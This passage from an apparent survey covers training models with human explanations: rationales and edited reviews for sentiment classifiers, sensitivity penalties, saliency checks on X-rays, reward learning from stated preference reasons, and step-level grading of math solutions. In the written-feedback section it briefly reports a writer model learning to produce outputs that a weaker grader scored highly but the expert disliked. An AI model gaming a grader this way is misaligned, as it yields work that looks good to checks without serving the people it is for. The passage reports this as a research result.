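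Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of model on either 1,707 reviews and their edited copies or about 3,400 unedited reviews, then tested each on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. Training on the edited data gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, gained 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points, while a smaller network without that earlier training gained 8.2 to 16.8.

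Editing a review took about five minutes, in which the annotators in the 2007 study could have labeled between three and 11 reviews, so comparing equal numbers of reviews favors the edits. Even so, more labels may not fully replace edits. BERT scored 88.3% on edited reviews after training on 19,000 originals, compared with 95.1% after training on the 1,707 originals and their edits. But that test favors a model trained on the same kind of edits, and the results for Amazon, Twitter and Yelp do not include a model trained on the 19,000 originals.

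A language model can also write the altered reviews. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated versions with looser, larger changes, and in some settings training on these produced better sentiment classifiers than training on the human edits. This saves the five minutes of human editing, but the language model's edits determine which features count, so its errors about the task can enter the training data.

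### From film reviews to shopping reviews

Rationales take less time than edits, and they can also help on text from other sources, as in the Yelp result that Katakkar and colleagues obtained with ELECTRA. Their training data were 1,200 of the film reviews that Zaidan's team had marked, with another 300 for tuning and 300 for testing. They trained both BERT and ELECTRA, with two methods:

- In joint training, one network predicts both the label and which words a person would mark.
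- In extract-then-classify, one network selects words, guided partly by the human marks, and a separate classifier sees only the selected words.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Test data | BERT: labels only | BERT: joint | BERT: extract | ELECTRA: labels only | ELECTRA: joint | ELECTRA: extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, same source | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
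| Film reviews with edits | 89.3 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
| Another film review set | 77.6 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| Amazon | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Yelp | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |

Joint training raised the average in nine of the ten comparisons on other data, mostly by a few points. Extract-then-classify raised it in only five, but produced the largest gains, on Amazon and Yelp. The 15.7-point gain for ELECTRA on Yelp partly reflects a weak starting point, since the older BERT scored 7.8 points higher there when both were trained only on output labels.

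Marking a quarter of the reviews was often enough. With joint training and 300 marked reviews, ELECTRA gained 6.2 points on Amazon and 5.5 on Yelp, and BERT gained 7.2 on Amazon. (Katakkar and colleagues write that BERT also gained about six points on Yelp, but their table has it going from 86.8% to 86.9%.)

More rationales sometimes gave worse results. BERT scored 77.8% on tweets with a quarter of the rationales and 73.2% with all of them. Katakkar and colleagues suspect that changing the number of rationales also changed the balance between the two training goals. If so, some of the benefit could come from having a second goal at all, not from what the annotators marked. A control with randomly marked words would help to separate these two effects. Katakkar and colleagues also describe an experiment that gives some indirect evidence that the marked content matters. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues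 (2021) randomly replaced words in the training texts. Replacing words in the marked passages lowered accuracy on all kinds of data, while replacing words elsewhere often raised accuracy on data from other sources.

Katakkar and colleagues also repeated the 2007 method with a linear SVM. Without rationales, the classifier scored between 48% and 56% on the other sources, little better than guessing. Adding rationales raised its score from 55.7% to 74.8% on Yelp and from 50.9% to 68.7% on Amazon. Training on just 300 reviews with rationales gave 72.0% on Yelp, compared with 55.7% from 1,200 reviews without them. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that rationales reduce the number of training examples needed, and it would hold even if they doubled the annotation time per review.

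### Why rationales did not help with inference

In natural language inference, a model predicts whether a premise, such as "a dog leaping off a boat", supports or contradicts a hypothesis, such as "dogs drinking water from pond". Katakkar and colleagues trained models on 6,318 such pairs with rationales. With joint training, BERT performed about the same, but ELECTRA's F1 score fell from 96.0 to 95.0 on test data from the same source and from 86.5 to 81.9 on a broader collection. With extract-then-classify, ELECTRA's scores fell much further, to 85.4 and 77.1 respectively.

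Katakkar and colleagues attribute the difference to how specific the marks are. Annotators marked 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, but 80% of those in the inference data. "Amazing" favors a positive label in almost any review, but whether "water" favors support or contradiction depends on the other sentence in the pair, so marking it in one pair helps little with the next.

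This account seems right about inference but explains the sentiment results less well. The marked words would help on a new source if they kept the same meaning there. But only 48% of the marked words that also occurred in Amazon reviews were associated with the same label there as in the film reviews, which is about chance. Even so, the gains on Amazon reviews were among the largest.

The inference rationales may also contain a spurious feature of their own. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) points out that annotators received different instructions for different labels, so the pattern of marks can reveal the label. After some training on texts reduced to their rationales, a model reached nearly 100% accuracy on them. Katakkar and colleagues similarly found that the marks in the two sentences shared 30% of their words in supporting pairs, compared with 9% in contradicting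 pairs. A network could learn from this that shared words mean support, and would then misjudge contradictions that repeat the premise's wording.

Training on edited data had the same difficulty. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, training on edited sentence pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 45% to 65% on pairs with an edited premise but lowered it from 78% to 74% on ordinary pairs. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), whom Katakkar and colleagues cite, found that the edits did not improve generalization to other inference data either. But Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), cited in the same paper, did obtain gains on inference, both on familiar data and on the broader collection. They used the rationales to guide attention, which determines how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. The failure may therefore come partly from the training method.

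Carton and colleagues studied which rationales help. On the MultiRC reading comprehension task, a BERT model trained on full passages scored 68%. When they gave the same model only the question and the human rationale, it scored 74%. When they randomly removed words from the rationales, the advantage lasted until about 40% were gone. Randomly adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. This matches the theory for linear classifiers, in which overlooking a relevant feature does more harm than marking an extra one. On fact-checking and inference data, more than 90% of the rationale had to remain for the advantage to last.

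Some rationales were misleading even though a person had marked them carefully. The model answered 26% of the MultiRC examples wrongly when given only the rationale. It would have answered about a quarter of those, or about 7% of all the examples, correctly with the full passage. Carton and colleagues changed the training to allow extra words and ignore unhelpful rationales. This improved accuracy by 3% on MultiRC but by only 0.4% on inference.

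### When a network satisfies the penalty and still uses the patch

The main objection to sensitivity penalties is that they control the network only in the immediate neighborhood of each training example. Suppose a patch has brightness $s$, which is 0 in every training image of one class and 1 in every image of the other. A small network could compute the score

$$z(s) = -5 + 50\max(0,\,s-0.4) - 50\max(0,\,s-0.6).$$

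The network's log-odds are −5 when the patch's brightness is below 0.4 and +5 when it is above 0.6, with a steep ramp between. The slope is zero at brightness 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero and the network fully meets the requirement. Its prediction still depends entirely on the patch, and changing the brightness from 0 to 1 raises the predicted probability from 0.7% to 99.3%.

Heo and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They trained a small network on two-dimensional data with a penalty on sensitivity to the vertical coordinate. The boundary between the classes was almost vertical at every training point but curved between them, so moving a point up or down could still change its class. A strong penalty on all the weights removed the curve. In the example above, such a penalty would keep the ramp's weights from reaching 50. Heo and colleagues also prove that, for a Gaussian process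 (a standard statistical model), a zero slope at the training points still lets the output change with the spurious feature, unless the whole function is very smooth. But extra smoothness also makes a network less able to use the right features.

Their remedy is to change the marked region and require the right answer anyway. If $m$ is 1 on the irrelevant features and 0 elsewhere, training minimizes

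$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha\max_{|\epsilon_d|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),\,y\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error and the second term uses the change $\epsilon$ that does the most damage, up to size $\kappa$ in each feature. For an image with the patch at 0, switching the patch to 1 raises the error from 0.007 to 5.0, so training now detects the dependence that the slope missed. This works only if $\kappa$ is large enough. With $\kappa=0.3$, the search would never reach the ramp and would find nothing wrong.

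A search for the worst change also gets harder as the marked region grows, and random changes are a poor substitute. Heo and colleagues consider a linear model with $D$ irrelevant features that each reveal the answer exactly, and one noisy relevant feature. With a noise variance of 0.1, training with random changes gives the relevant feature half the total weight when $D$ is 10, but only 1% when $D$ is 990. Heo and colleagues therefore combine the search with the sensitivity penalty. The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst group of images.

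| Training | Digits beside a decoy | Leaf disease | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output labels only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The decoy fills half of each digit image, which makes it a harder version of the gray patch. Heo and colleagues replaced the background of the leaf test images with a uniform color. This checks whether the network has stopped using the background, but not whether it works outside the laboratory.

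On the skin images, the improvement came with more missed cancers. Colorful patches appear in about half of the images of harmless lesions. A network trained only on output labels recognized 80% of the cancers but wrongly classified 44% of the harmless lesions without a patch as cancer. With both methods, the network classified about 70% of each of these groups correctly. Whether that is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm, and the marks on the patches contain no information about that.

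The objection is therefore correct about using the penalty alone. Changing the marked features is a better way both to train the network and to check it, but a developer must be able to alter those features separately from the rest of the input. This is possible for a patch or background in an image, which can be replaced with a uniform color, but there is no such simple replacement for the sarcasm in a review.

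### Saliency maps and accuracy on X-rays

A developer might instead check the saliency map after training, assuming that a network that responds to the right region has learned the right rule. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption on chest X-rays. For detecting an enlarged heart, they drew 90% of the sick patients in the training set from one collection of X-rays and 10% from another, and reversed the shares in the test set. For detecting pneumonia, they did the same with the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

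They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. They also measured the overlap between the parts of the image the network was most sensitive to and the region that should matter, where 1 is a perfect match. That region was a circle that excluded the edges of the image for the heart, and a set of boxes around the affected areas for pneumonia.

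| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Region outside scrambled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

GradMask is another sensitivity penalty. Activation matching penalizes differences between the network's activations for an image and for a copy with the pixels outside the marked region scrambled. On pneumonia, activation matching gave the best result, although its overlap was slightly lower than with no feature feedback. GradMask had the best overlap on that task but did no better than chance. But on a synthetic task with a box in one corner, overlap and accuracy rose together.

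One likely reason is that the difference between two sets of X-rays, unlike a box in a corner, may not be confined to one part of the image. If one hospital's machine gives all images a slightly different contrast, that difference also appears inside the lungs, and marking the shoulders as irrelevant does not remove it. Viviano and colleagues add that a filter the network has learned inside the marked region can also respond to similar shapes outside it. They caution that they used small samples and extreme shifts.

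Without a shift, feature feedback could considerably worsen performance. When the two collections contributed equal shares of sick patients, activation matching lowered the AUC for enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.63. In the pneumonia data without the shift, it lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60. GradMask changed each figure by only 0.01. Viviano and colleagues also chose their settings on validation data with the same reversed shares as the test set. A developer who does not know how the data will shift has no such validation set, and would find it harder to tell whether a method will help.

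### What larger models already know

For some tasks, people may have nothing to add. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, built an artificial task in which explanations of earlier examples contained information that a language model otherwise had trouble inferring. When the model could look up those explanations, it scored above 95%, compared with below 65% without them. The same approach gave no improvement on three existing data sets, one of them the inference data. Hase and Bansal suggest that for some tasks a pretrained model already knows what the explanation says or can infer it from the input. (Experiments that train language models on such written explanations raise further questions and come later.)

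More recent work has not settled when rationales help. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes earlier results as mixed and cites another 2025 finding that rationales do not necessarily improve classification on data from other sources. It also cites a 2022 comparison in which guiding the model's attention worked better than training it to predict the rationales as a side task, the approach behind Katakkar and colleagues' joint training. Much of this research still uses models like BERT, which are far smaller than current language models. Current models can sort both reviews and newsgroup posts without any labeled examples, so the 2021 gains in sorting reviews are mainly of historical interest.

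The leaf images are different because general training can teach a model what a diseased leaf looks like, but not that one laboratory's nutrient solution happened to coincide with the disease. A model trained further on those images can still learn that association. A person who knows how the laboratory took the photographs can supply a feature label that the model could not have inferred.

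## Experiments that learn a reward from the reasons for a preference

The researchers in the leaf classifier experiments knew which leaves were diseased, but only the person choosing knows which of two films or routes suits them better. A learner therefore has to infer a reward, a rule that scores every option by what the person wants. It usually does this from the person's comparisons alone, but several groups have tested whether adding the person's reasons helps.

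If reasons do help, it may be because each query yields more information, because people choose more carefully, or because the designer had already listed the right features. If the last explanation is correct, reasons would help little in a task where nobody has such a list.

### What one comparison leaves open

Suppose a forager prefers mushroom A, which is green, tall and light, to mushroom B, which is brown, flat and heavy. Green, tall and light each have a weight, and a mushroom's score is the sum of the weights for the features it has. Each weight can be 1 (the forager likes the feature), 0 (doesn't care) or −1 (dislikes it), so there are 27 possible reward functions. B has none of the three features, so A scores higher if the weights add up to more than zero.

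| What the forager tells the learner | Possible rewards left |
|---|---|
| "I prefer A" | 10 |
| "I prefer A, and I prefer its color" | 6 |
| "I prefer A, and only the color mattered" | 1 |

Ten rewards fit the bare comparison. The forager likes green in six of them, doesn't care about it in three, and dislikes it in one, where being tall and light makes up for the color. More comparisons would settle whether the forager likes green, but each one takes the forager's time.

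### Using the features a person leaves out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, built a query that asks for all of this. The person chooses a mushroom, then says for each feature which mushroom they prefer, and finally describes in their own words which features mattered. The learner fits the Bradley–Terry model to both kinds of choice and minimizes

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{mushrooms}} + \beta\,L_{\text{features}},$$

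where each $L$ measures how badly the reward predicts that kind of choice. Equal weighting, $\beta = 0.5$, worked best.

The learner also assumes that any feature the person did not mention was irrelevant to the choice. It copies the comparison, swaps some or all of those features between the two mushrooms, and keeps the same winner. If the forager mentions only color, one copy has a green, flat, heavy mushroom beating a brown, tall, light one. If there are six features and the person mentions one, a single answer can produce 31 copies.

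The original comparison and its copies in the example can all be true only if the weight on color is larger than the other two weights combined, ignoring signs. Only one reward meets this condition if each weight must be −1, 0 or 1, but many do if the weights can take finer values, because the features shape and weight may then still matter a little. Peng and colleagues chose this cautious version over assuming that the person never cares about an unmentioned feature.

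Even so, an omission can create a false output label. Suppose the true weights are 5 for green, 3 for tall and 3 for light, and the forager mentions only color because it matters most. A beats B by 11 points. After the swap, the green mushroom loses by one point, but the learner records it as the winner.

Peng and colleagues first used a program as the forager. The mushrooms had six features, and the reward depended on one, three or all six of them. The feature-by-feature answers and the swapping each improved the learned reward, and combining them worked best. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. They report the results as learning curves and give no overall figure for the number of comparisons saved.

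A second test used flights with eight features, such as price and number of stops. It also used descriptions of preferences that people had written for an earlier study, for example "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features. The method again needed fewer comparisons than the usual approach.

The gain in both tests comes from getting more information per query, but it depends on the designer's list of features. The true rewards were weighted sums of exactly the features the learner had. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences do not break down into features this way. For example, someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, color or size.

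Peng and colleagues also recruited 36 people, 12 for each kind of query, and had each person answer 30 queries. The results were similar to those of the simulation. However, the participants were given a reward and taught to calculate each mushroom's score from it, rather than asked for their own tastes, so the study shows that people can report a rule they have just read.

The results on effort are hard to interpret. People who answered the full query did not take significantly longer than people who only compared mushrooms. Those who gave feature-by-feature answers without a description did take longer, although they had less to do than the full-query group. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters feels more natural. With 12 people per group, the difference could also be due to chance.

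### Asking which feature mattered most

A simpler query adds only one question to each comparison. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed people two ways for an autonomous car to drive through the same scene, then asked which was better and which feature was most responsible for their preference. The seven features included speed, distance to other cars and distance from the center of the lane.

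The learner expects some wrong answers. If $\theta_f$ is the weight on feature $f$ and $\Delta_f$ is how much the two drives differ in it, the probability that the person names $f$ is

$$P(f) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta_f|\Delta_f|)}{\sum_i \exp(\beta\,\theta_i|\Delta_i|)},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable person. If three features contribute 2, 1 and 0 to the difference and $\beta = 1$, the person names the first 67% of the time, the second 24% and the third 9%.

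In simulations, this made the learner robust to random errors. Even when the feature answers were guesses, the learner did about as well as with comparisons alone. But every comparison in that test was correct, and guesses do not favor any one feature. A driver who always blames speed when the real problem is the distance to other cars would mislead the learner in the same direction every time.

Ten students then answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the extra question. In ten new scenes, they chose between the driving styles learned from each set, and they preferred the style learned with the extra question 74% of the time. The experiment matched the number of queries but not the time spent answering them.

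Part of the benefit may have come from better comparisons. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated how reliably people picked the drive that suited them, using a coefficient like $\beta$. The coefficient was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for those with a feature question. For two drives half a point apart, people would choose correctly 69% of the time without the feature question and 94% with it. Participants felt that the extra question helped them compare. But the algorithm had also picked pairs that differed in few features, to make the feature question informative. Basu and colleagues suspect that this made the comparisons easier, and a designer could select such pairs without asking for reasons.

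### Teaching a robot a feature it lacks

A person cannot name a feature that is missing from the list. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop and someone pushes the arm away. If the robot's only features are the cup's tilt and height above the table, no choice of weights explains the push.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot detects this and asks for feature traces. To give one, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is absent. The robot trains a small neural network to output a value that decreases along each trace, adds that value to its list of features, and uses the original push to set the new feature's weight.

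Each trace provides many comparisons, because every pair of positions along it is one. Traces in one experiment averaged 39 positions, and a trace of that length gives 741 ordered pairs. Bobu and colleagues compared traces with demonstrations of the whole task, from which a standard method infers the entire reward. In three tasks with one missing feature each, traces gave a more accurate reward at every amount of data, although the demonstrations were longer, averaging 61 positions. A trace isolates one feature and includes positions to avoid, while a demonstration shows mostly good positions and doesn't separate what matters from how much it matters.

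Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to experts' features than to random ones. Rewards built on these features were more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot.

Bobu and colleagues told participants which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify which features are missing. All 12 participants had technical backgrounds. Spurious correlations between the positions and orientations of the robot's parts made it hard for the network to learn from both together, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. A follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extends the method to cases where people teach every feature separately and then demonstrate the combined task.

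### Breaking answers into claims

Two answers from a language model can differ in many ways that no designer has listed, and annotators may not notice the differences. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tried to improve the comparison with an interface that uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims. The interface fades claims that are less relevant to the question and links similar claims in the two answers. The annotator still gives only an output label, so any gain comes from better judgment, not from extra information passed to the learner.

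Each of 160 participants made five comparisons with the interface and five without it. Their choices matched the labels in an existing preference data set 66.3% of the time with the interface and 61.6% without. Among the 138 participants who were not fully certain of their answers, the interface raised agreement by 6.4 percentage points. The interface added 18 seconds per comparison on average.

Whether that is worth the time depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. If they are random and independent, a majority vote needs about half as many labels at 66.3% accuracy as at 61.6%. The interface would then save time overall whenever an ordinary comparison takes longer than 18 seconds, which is likely when each answer has at least five sentences. A majority vote would not remove systematic errors. Accuracy here means agreement with earlier human choices, so an annotator who shared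 those people's biases would count as accurate.

The study used only ten pairs of answers. Shi and colleagues also warn that the software could introduce its own bias through the claims it highlights, and that the interface is poorly suited to judging tone or style. One participant pointed out that someone who reads only the claims may miss the overall impression of the text.

### Attaching reasons to preference pairs

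Other researchers keep the comparisons and add a stated reason to each. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly to favor the preferred answer. They added a second goal, which is to predict the reason $r$ from the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y$ and the rejected answer $y'$:

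$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\, y \succ y').$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model and $\gamma$ sets how much the reasons count.

After training on 3,000 pairs with reasons, the model's answers beat those of the starting model about 60% of the time, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without reasons, reaching the same rate took 9,000 pairs. Models, not people, wrote the reasons. In the main experiments, the model that Just and colleagues were training wrote its own, after being shown which answer had won. The threefold saving in pairs therefore took no extra annotator time and did not come from new human knowledge.

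The reasons may instead have directed training towards features that the model could already recognize. In one data set, the preferred answers averaged 784 characters and the rejected ones 978. Yet DPO alone produced a model whose answers were more than five times as long as those of the model trained with reasons. Just and colleagues observed that answers became much shorter when the reasons mentioned conciseness. General reasons, such as clarity or directness, also worked faster than detailed ones about a particular pair, probably because they apply to many pairs.

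Training on wrong reasons made the model much worse. When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons so that each belonged to a different pair, the model won less than 1% of comparisons against the one trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%. They did not compare these models with one trained on no reasons. But the original reasons gave only a moderate advantage over plain DPO, so the model trained on shuffled reasons is probably worse than one trained on none. Random feature answers did not do this kind of harm in Basu and colleagues' simulations, probably because their learner treated each answer as uncertain evidence, whereas Just and colleagues' training pushes the model to reproduce every reason as written.

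### Comparing a model's reasons with a person's

People's reasons seem to contain information that current models lack. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for a bad reason. In one example, a model prefers the right answer about the French Revolution for its structure and calls both answers factually correct, while the human critic points out historical errors in the other answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, 26% of its critiques were flawed by this standard, compared with 44% for a smaller reward model.

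The standard is imperfect because a critique counts as flawed if its main points do not match the human's, even when they include a valid reason that the human overlooked.

To see how much the human critiques helped, Wang and colleagues labeled 49 model critiques by hand as sound or flawed. GPT-5 mini matched these labels 49% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and 86% of the time when it measured how much each one overlapped with the main points of a human critique. Wang and colleagues then trained two small reward models with an extra reward for this overlap, given only when the model's choice was also correct. Both became more accurate than models rewarded only for correct choices.

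Human critiques are expensive, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 12,000 pairs with critiques and 48,000 with choices only. A second model learns from the critiques to write a checklist of points that a good critique should cover, then produces such checklists for the other pairs. If a critique gets $m$ points right, misses $u$ and misstates $e$, its score is

$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

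The score is 0.67 when three points are right, one is missed and one is misstated. A misstated point adds twice as much to the denominator as a missed one. This training improved the reward models on all seven benchmarks. The checklist is in effect a list of features that nobody had to write in advance, though another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted the initial lists from the human critiques.

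### Written feedback in place of scores

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models can be trained with a small number of expert comments. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories in one task, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments in the other. The "expert" was also a model, a version of Claude Opus, so the study measures the number of expert judgments, not human time.

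A weaker model did the routine grading. Training against its scores worked at first, but eventually the writer learned to produce outputs that scored well but that the expert disliked. Ye and Benton then collected new written feedback from the expert, updated the grader and resumed training. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered, where 100% is the improvement from having the expert score every output. Scoring every output took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments.

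| How the grader used expert feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| In its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| As training data | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

For research plans, putting the feedback in the grader's instructions worked no better than using no feedback. Training on the feedback worked far better in both tasks, though Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

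These savings reflect both the comments and the use of a grader, since any grader reduces how often the expert has to judge. A more direct test of the comments used equal numbers of expert judgments on stories. A grader trained only on the expert's scores failed within 200 training steps of each update, while one trained on the full comments lasted much longer. However, one grader wrote out its assessment before scoring and the other produced a number directly, so the format may account for part of the difference.

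In another version, the grader learned from the written comments alone and did as well as it had with both comments and scores. This is unusual evidence that reasons can replace output labels, although a detailed comment on a story usually reveals how good the expert thought it was.

A human expert would also take longer to write such a comment than to give a score. Both tasks require reading the same 1,000-word text, so the extra time may be small for a brief remark but considerable for the long reports the expert model produced.

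### How well people know their own reasons

Using a model in place of the expert avoids a possible problem with human feedback, which is that people can be wrong about why they prefer something. An influential view in psychology, associated with Nisbett and Wilson, is that people mostly construct their explanations afterwards. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested this view with choices much like those in the mushroom experiments.

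Morris and colleagues asked participants to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of the plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from each person's choices and correlated them with the reported weights, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

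About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned money for accuracy, identified the weights less accurately, with correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So participants were not merely inferring their reasons from their own behavior.

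By another measure, the nine reported weights contained between 72% and 81% of the information in the weights estimated from 100 choices. This suggests asking people directly could save many comparisons. But the participants gave their reports after making those choices, and the researchers had told them beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, so people asked at the outset might know less. The accuracy of the reports also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits that Morris and colleagues measured predicted whose reports would be accurate.

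These results seem to conflict with Wu's experiment, in which annotators rarely objected to a secretly switched choice, but the tasks were very different. Morris and colleagues gave people a fixed list of attributes and asked how much weight they had given each one across many choices. Wu's annotators had to explain a single choice between two passages of text, with no list to remind them what they might have considered. Wu's task is closer to how people usually label data for language models.

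## Experiments that grade the steps of a language model's reasoning

Process supervision means grading each step in a model's written reasoning. Researchers have tested it almost entirely on mathematics, because a program can check the final answers and a person can usually tell which step went wrong.

### A right answer by a wrong step

Suppose a model has to work out someone's chance of winning a raffle with 16 of the 64 tickets. It writes:

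1. The chance is 16/64.
2. Crossing out the 6 in both numbers gives 1/4.
3. That is 25%.

Outcome supervision would accept this solution, since 25% is correct. Process supervision would mark step 2 as wrong, because crossing out digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. For someone with 36 tickets, the same trick gives 75%, but the true chance is about 56%. Like the corner rule in the toy images, the trick matches the label in this example but fails in other cases.

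Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained reward models on both kinds of label. Their annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and pointed to the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it then counts as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. The raffle solution would get these labels:

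| Step | Label from the final answer | Label from the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is 16/64 | Correct | Correct |
| Cross out the sixes | Correct | Incorrect |
| That is 25% | Correct | Incorrect |

An outcome reward model is a language model that learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct, while a process reward model learns to predict whether each step is correct.

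### Choosing answers and training on steps

Developers can use either reward model to choose among answers. Uesato and colleagues generated 96 solutions to each problem and chose an answer by weighted vote. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, each with an estimated 30% chance of being correct, and one gives 14, with an estimated 80% chance. The weights add up to 0.9 for 12 and 0.8 for 14, so the system chooses 12 and presents the highest-rated of the three solutions that reached it.

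The scores can also serve as a training signal. In one version, the model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the process reward model picked the best one, and the model continued from there until it reached an answer. It then trained on the solutions built this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a common formula for turning a step's score into a reward:

$$r_t = \log q_\psi(z_t \text{ correct} \mid x, z_{1:t}).$$

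Here $x$ is the problem, $z_{1:t}$ are the steps so far, and $q_\psi$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that step $t$ is correct. A step rated 95% gets a penalty of 0.05, while a step rated 10% gets a penalty of 2.3.

The formula also penalizes length, because every step lowers the score. Twenty steps rated 95% each total about −1.0, as do three steps rated 95%, 95% and 40%, although the three-step solution probably contains a mistake. Giving a point for each correct step would instead reward length, since the model could raise its score by adding trivial steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares the two kinds of reward in small language models, warns that process feedback can produce overly long reasoning unless something also constrains the solution as a whole.

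### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. The outcome-trained model saw human-written steps only in the five worked examples in its prompt. The researchers had it generate solutions, trained it on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. They trained the process-trained model to imitate complete human-written solutions. An outcome label was at most four tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while a written solution had hundreds.

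The table shows the share of test problems with a wrong final answer and the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contained at least one wrong step. For each model, annotators judged the steps in 200 solutions with correct final answers.

| Model trained on | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
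| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced almost equally good answers, but the model trained on final answers more often reached them through faulty reasoning. In one solution about face masks, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer.

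The human step labels added little once there was an outcome reward model, reducing wrong steps from 4.4% to 3.5%, or about two solutions in 200. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to grade steps by itself. Its predictions agreed with the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer internally. Using an outcome reward model to select training solutions also cut the share of wrong steps from 12.4% to 5.5% in the model trained without human-written steps.

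The process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model and was then trained further on 9,856 step labels, so this experiment does not test whether step labels can replace outcome labels. Under distribution shift, on pre-algebra problems from a harder collection, every model got between 60 and 70% wrong, with no visible pattern by type of supervision.

The human effort required for the two kinds of label is hard to compare. The annotated solutions had about six steps each, so an annotator could label about six steps at once by pointing to one mistake, but had to follow the whole argument to find it. For final-answer labels, a person has to provide the correct answer only once per problem. A program can then check any number of solutions against it, so Uesato and colleagues could label about 680,000 solutions, 96 for each of 7,118 training problems, without further human work.

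### Harder problems and more step labels

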